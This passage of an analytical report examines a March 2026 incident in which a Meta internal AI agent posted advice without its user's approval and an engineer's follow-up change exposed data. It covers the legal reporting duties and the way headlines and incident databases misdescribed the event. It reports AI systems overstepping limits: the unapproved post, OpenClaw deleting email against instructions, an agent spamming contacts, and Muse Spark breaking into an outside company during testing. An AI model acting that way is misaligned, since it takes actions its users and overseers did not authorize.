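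That case would be much weaker if the data included many people's private messages, or if the access records had gaps. The guidelines advise a company in doubt to "err on the side of caution and notify". Meta's SEV1 rating does not establish whether the exposure had to be reported, because the rating may have been based more on the exposure of company data than on any risk to users.

The duty to keep a record is clearer, because it has no exception for low risk. If the exposure was a breach under the GDPR, Meta had to document the facts, the effects and its response. The guidelines also recommend recording the reasons for any decision not to notify the regulator. Meta had not documented the small password incident because it did not consider the incident a breach. The regulator found that the failure to document it broke the law, even though Meta may not have had to report it. Meta's internal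 incident report from March could meet much of the duty to keep a record if it covers the required points.

The regulator could also examine whether Meta's security was adequate in March. A breach does not prove that security was inadequate, and the regulator considered the two separately in the password case. It imposed the largest fine because Facebook Lite's servers lacked the password-removing software that Meta used elsewhere. A similar finding about March would require a similarly specific gap, such as a missing check on changes to access rights. It is unknown whether the additional issues in Meta's incident report included such a gap.

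### Meta's order with the Federal Trade Commission

Meta is under a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order followed a settlement in which the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion. Among other things, the order requires Meta to give employees access to stored tables of user information only if they have a business need.

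The March exposure is directly relevant to that requirement if the data was in such tables, because employees who were not supposed to see user data could open it. The exposure does not by itself prove a violation, because the order requires Meta to design, implement and maintain access controls, and a single engineer's mistake can defeat a reasonable control for two hours. The FTC would need to know which control failed and whether Meta had reason to expect the failure.

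The order restricts what data employees can open, but it probably did not require Meta to report the March exposure as an incident. Its reporting rule covers incidents in which outside parties, such as app developers, obtain or use people's information in violation of Meta's terms. Meta must report these to the FTC within 30 days of confirming them if they affect at least 500 users. An exposure limited to Meta's own employees does not appear to qualify, however many users it affects.

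### The California and New York AI laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force at the time of the incident. It requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" involving their own models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
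- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. On the known facts, the March event fits none of the four categories. The last is the closest because the agent posted without its user's approval, but no source reports that it deceived anyone. Wrong technical advice on an internal forum is also weak evidence of a catastrophic risk.

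SB 53 might not have applied to Meta's agent. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Meta has not identified the model its agent used. If another company had developed the model, that company, rather than Meta, would have had to report a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in March. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Act's definition of such an incident now largely follows California's, so a similar event in 2027 would probably not qualify either.

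The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to describing the March post. It included cases in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request. But such an event counted only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An unapproved forum post would hardly have met that standard.

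### Public responses from regulators

The main news accounts of the March incident do not quote any regulator or legislator. The OECD lists the event in its AI incident monitor, but the summary is AI-generated, and the page carries a notice that the monitor's contents should not be treated as the organization's official views. The lack of a public statement does not show whether Meta notified a regulator, because Article 33 notifications go to the authority, not the public.

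## What "rogue AI agent" meant in the headlines

The Information, The Verge, The Decoder and Landymore at Futurism all called the agent "rogue" in their headlines. The word fits the unapproved post better than it fits the exposure, which followed from a change an engineer made. Many headlines treated the two as one event, and some later articles and incident records included details that appear in no early report.

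### Who exposed the data, headline by headline

Verbs such as "triggers", "led to" and "sparked" allow for the possibility that a person acted on what the agent did and so exposed the data, while "exposes" attributes the exposure directly to the agent.

| Outlet or writer | What the agent does in the headline | Uses "rogue" | Mentions the engineer who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | "Triggers" a security alert | Yes | No |
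| The Verge | "Led to" a serious incident | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | "Caused" a serious incident | Yes | No |
| Landymore | "Triggers" an emergency | Yes | No |
| The Guardian | Gives an instruction that "causes" a leak | No | No |
| Engadget | "Sparked" an incident | No | No |
| Knowles | "Exposes" sensitive data | No | No |
| ITPro | Gives advice that an engineer "trusted" | No | Yes |

Only ITPro's headline attributes the exposure to a person, an engineer who "ended up exposing user data". But it leaves out that the agent posted without approval, so someone who read only that headline would probably assume the engineer had consulted the agent.

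The articles are usually more exact than their headlines. Engadget wrote in its first sentence that the agent's unauthorized action "led to an employee creating a security breach". Knowles corrected her own headline in her first sentence, writing that the agent's faulty guidance "led an engineer to expose" the data. TechCrunch also reported that the person who asked the question acted on the advice. The Verge mentioned an employee in its first sentence only as the person who received inaccurate advice, but later explained that an employee acted on it.

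The wording of The Information's opening matters most because so much other coverage drew on it. Jyoti Mann wrote that the agent triggered the alert "by taking action without approval that led to the exposure" of the data. The next paragraphs, which are also free to read, cover events only up to the unapproved post and do not mention the employee who followed the advice. A writer who had only the free paragraphs would know that the agent had posted something and that data had become accessible, but would have to guess how the post led to the exposure.

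### Errors in later coverage

At least one writer seems to have guessed wrong. On 19 March, about a day after The Information's story, Harvey (2026) wrote in *This Week in AI*, a column on the technology site eWeek, that the agent had "posted unauthorized analysis of company and user data on an internal forum". The agent had actually analyzed a technical question and posted advice. In Harvey's version, the post itself contains the sensitive material, so the exposure could have happened without a second employee. The column first ran in The Neuron, a newsletter from eWeek's sister publication, and the mistake probably started there, since no earlier example is known.

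The error changes what Meta would have had to fix. If the agent had published sensitive data, it would have needed access to that data, and Meta could have prevented the exposure by restricting that access. No source reports that the agent had such access, so the restriction might have made no difference in March.

Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* gives the agent more initiative than it had. According to the article, the agent "spotted a forum post and took initiative", but an engineer had given it the question to analyze. An agent that looks for questions by itself would be a different product from one that does more than it was asked, and it would raise the question of who had set it to watch the forum. Gadget Review also wrote that the agent's response "temporarily granted" employees access, although the same article later attributes the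 access to configuration changes that followed the advice. Even "configuration changes" is more specific than the early reports, which do not identify the change.

Another claim is that the agent bypassed Meta's access controls. Its origin is unknown, and the early reports do not support it. Meta maintained that the agent only answered a question, and no source contradicts that. The confusion may come from The Information's first sentence, which mentions that the agent had no approval to act and that the employees had no authorization to see the data. A hurried reader could combine the two and conclude that the agent accessed data without authorization.

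ComplexDiscovery's list of exposed material, which included proprietary code and business strategies, has no known origin either. It could come from the subscriber-only part of The Information's article, but it would be odd for Engadget and Privacy Guides to leave out such a striking detail when both repeated others from that article. More likely, somebody illustrated "company data" with plausible examples such as source code, a believable guess for almost any software company, and later readers took them for facts.

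### The entries in two incident databases

News articles go out of date, but researchers and officials may consult incident databases for years. Two of these databases list the March event.

The AI Incident Database lists the exposure as Incident 1471, in an entry edited by Daniel Atherton and based on a single article from The Verge. The description is mostly sound. It separates the agent's post from the employee's decision to follow the advice, and "rogue" appears only in the title of the attached article. The entry's own title is less precise, because in it the advice itself "allegedly exposed" the data.

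Almost every statement in the entry is qualified with "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". This protects the database from repeating a false accusation, but it hides differences in the strength of the evidence. For example, the entry says the agent was "purportedly similar to OpenClaw", although Meta's own spokesperson made that comparison. It hedges just as much when it says the advice caused the exposure, a claim based on an incident report that outsiders have not seen.

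The entry's structured fields are its least reliable part. They give the incident date as 18 March, which is almost certainly the date of the news. They list Meta's users among the parties allegedly harmed, although nobody has reported that anyone opened a user's data. They also list the agent among the parties that allegedly "developed and deployed" an AI system, which makes little sense and is probably a result of using a standard form. Researchers who count or sort incidents are more likely to use these fields than the description.

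The OECD monitor marks its text as AI-generated, and its entry contains more errors. It describes a "rogue AI agent" whose advice and unapproved action led to the exposure, without mentioning the employee who followed the advice. It also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", mistaking a comparison with another product for the agent's name. Its explanation of why the event counts as an incident cites agents that attacked company systems, disrupted operations and stole data, none of which happened in the March incident. The software that wrote the entry apparently processed an article about several cases and used all of them to classify one.

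The monitor defines an "incident" as an event that has caused harm and a "hazard" as one that could. The OECD entry classifies the March event as an incident because harms "have occurred", based partly on the stolen data and attacks from the other cases. The exposure might qualify without them, since unauthorized access to private data can count as a harm to privacy even if nobody uses the data. But the entry does not make that argument separately, so the error about the other cases also weakens the classification.

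Both databases had similar problems with a different event in August, when a Meta model broke into another company's system during a security test. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page dates that incident to 5 August, the day Meta disclosed it, although the test had taken place earlier. The OECD monitor has three entries for it:

- OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the model as "misconfigured", when the mistake was in the test environment, and states that no damage occurred.
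- OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) correctly places the misconfiguration with the testing company and reports that the model modified the other company's systems.
- OECD's *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) combines the break-in with an unrelated fine.

Anyone who counted these entries would find three incidents instead of one, and the entries differ on whether the model had changed anything. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its information does not represent the OECD's official views, but the disclaimer does not identify which details are wrong. A report that cites the database can also repeat an entry's errors, and its readers may trust them more than they would have trusted a news headline.

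### Three meanings of "rogue"

In 2026, journalists and commentators used "rogue" to describe agents that acted without permission, agents that disobeyed instructions, and AI that escapes human control. These are different failures, and the evidence for each in the March incident varies.

The Information used "rogue" to mean "taking action without approval", a definition it gave in the same sentence. The March post fits this meaning because, according to internal messages that The Information saw, it was posted without the employee's approval. The usage was already common for OpenClaw. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), from early February, describes how software engineer Chris Boyd set up the agent to email him a news digest each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it sent more than 500 messages to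 him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd said it had gone rogue, but he blamed "half-baked" software that someone had put together haphazardly. He did not suggest that the agent had intentions of its own.

An agent can disobey only if it has been given an instruction. The standard example is OpenClaw, which deleted Summer Yue's email after she had told it to confirm before acting. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that "ignored her commands". Nobody has reported such an instruction in the March case. If the engineer had told the agent not to post, or Meta had built that rule into its prompt, the agent would have been rogue in this sense too.

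The two Meta cases are easy to confuse. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) described the March incident as the second time in a month that an agent "went rogue at Meta". The first was Yue's case, which did not involve Meta's in-house agent.

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), an essay that Fortune published on 27 March, lists three events: an agent that published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, the deletion of Yue's email, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. It does not include the SEV1 incident. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, wrote that "Three in three weeks is a pattern" and called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development.

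Krueger may have omitted the Meta incident because he wrote his essay before The Information broke the story. He placed Yue's case "two weeks ago", which suggests he was writing about two weeks after her 23 February post, although the essay appeared more than four weeks after it. His silence is therefore weak evidence that he considered the incident and rejected it. It would also have been a poor example for him, since he describes AI systems "disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown", and no source reports that Meta's agent did either.

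Escaping human control is the most serious of the three meanings. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The March incident did not fit this description. The agent posted one answer, and employees closed the exposure within about two hours. The agent is not known to have resisted anything or kept acting after the post.

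Some coverage nevertheless described the incident as a loss of control. Harvey's headline referred to "a Loss of Control", and Engadget called it the latest case in which employees "have lost control over an AI agent". This is fair in the everyday sense, because the engineer who made the request did not control whether the answer was posted. But readers who know the phrase from AI safety debates would take it to mean something far worse.

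OWASP, a security organization that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has separate entries for rogue agents and for the exploitation of human trust in its 2026 list for AI agents. The distinction helps here because the March incident involved both an agent that overstepped and a person who trusted it, though neither entry fits perfectly. OWASP defines rogue agents as those that depart harmfully from their intended function or authorized scope, and nobody outside Meta knows what scope this agent had. The entry on trust mostly covers attackers or designs that take advantage of a user, whereas this person may simply have believed a wrong answer. Still, the two problems need different remedies, such as an approval step for the first and automatic checks on risky changes for the second.

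### The August break-in

The word "rogue" fits the August incident better. Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an outside company's system during a cybersecurity test Meta was running with Irregular, a testing company. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that an error in setting up the test environment had let the model reach the public internet. One of her sources said the model had also changed the company's internal systems. Maundrill (2026) reported in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described it as the third such case in recent weeks.

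In August the model itself broke into a company that had no part in the test. In March a person made the harmful change, and only Meta employees could access the exposed data. Yet The Information used "rogue" in its headline about March and "hacked" in its headline about August, although Mann reported both stories. "Hacked" is more informative because it tells readers what the model did.

Other outlets did use the word "rogue" in August. The headline of *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described Meta as admitting that its agents had "gone rogue", but the spokesperson Osmonbekov quoted had said only that the model behaved as other companies' models had. Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, used the word for the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together.

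Even for these cases, people disagreed about how much to blame the model. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) described "an alarming pattern of malicious behavior" and models that planned attacks without specific direction, but she also asked whether the test's design, including its reduced safeguards, had encouraged the behavior. Javvad Malik, a security adviser at the training company KnowBe4, told Maundrill that people should not assume an AI had "independently decided to become a cybercriminal", because people had given it internet access, tools and an objective. His point concerns the AI's motive, and the break-in was still unauthorized.

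Blunt Rochester also asked what Meta expected from more capable models, and gave examples: acquiring resources, establishing a lasting presence in a system, copying their own weights, and resisting shutdown. These are much closer to what researchers mean by loss of control, and the March accounts describe none of them. She further asked whether any Meta model had previously gained unauthorized access to the internet or to outside systems. Meta could have answered that truthfully without mentioning the March agent, which posted on an internal forum.

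Meta promised a "full retrospective" on the August break-in and probably published one by mid-September. The evidence is the title of a 16 September newsletter in *This Week In AI Docs*, where Ball (2026) wrote that Meta gave the breached website fifteen words. This strongly suggests that Meta had released some account by then and that Ball thought it said too little about the site, but the title doesn't show how complete the account was. Meta has not publicly promised a retrospective on the March incident.

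### Whether the word was fair

The best argument for "rogue" is that in ordinary use the word does not have to imply rebellion. A rogue trader is an employee who makes trades the bank has not authorized, perhaps hoping to earn it money. In the same sense, a rogue agent is one that does something its user did not approve, which is what made the March incident unusual. Employees have always followed bad advice, but here a program published the advice when its user had asked only for an analysis. A blander headline about inaccurate technical guidance could have left that out.

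Several Slashdot readers objected to the word "rogue" the day after the story broke. One wrote that it implies intent, and others that the agent was "working as designed". Another asked readers to imagine that a colleague named Bob had posted wrong advice publicly instead of replying in private. This reader argued that people would say the company lacked controls against human error, not that Bob had gone rogue.

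The comparison with Bob works well for the wrong advice, since anyone can make a mistake, but less well for the post. Bob can decide whether to publish his own answer, whereas the agent was working for an engineer who had not made that decision. If an assistant sent out a draft that a manager had only asked to see, colleagues would reasonably say the assistant had acted without permission, even if it was sent by accident.

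The objection about design is harder to answer. A rogue trader breaks a limit the bank has set. The March agent acted without its user's approval, but Meta may have permitted this, for example through a setting that let the agent answer forum questions. In that case, "rogue" would blame the program for how Meta configured it. The word would fit much better if the agent had ignored an instruction to ask first. Meta has not published the settings or the engineer's request, so the headline writers could not have known which was true.

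Neither possibility justifies using the word "rogue" for the exposure. The agent did not expose the data, but a headline that connects a "rogue AI" directly to a data breach will lead many readers to think it did. An accurate headline could have been about the same length: "Meta engineer exposes data after AI agent posts unapproved advice".

In November, a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg described unexpected messages from Meta's consumer agent Muse as "unbidden actions". "Unbidden" would also have described the March post more precisely than "rogue", without implying that the internal agent had broken a rule or changed who could open the data.
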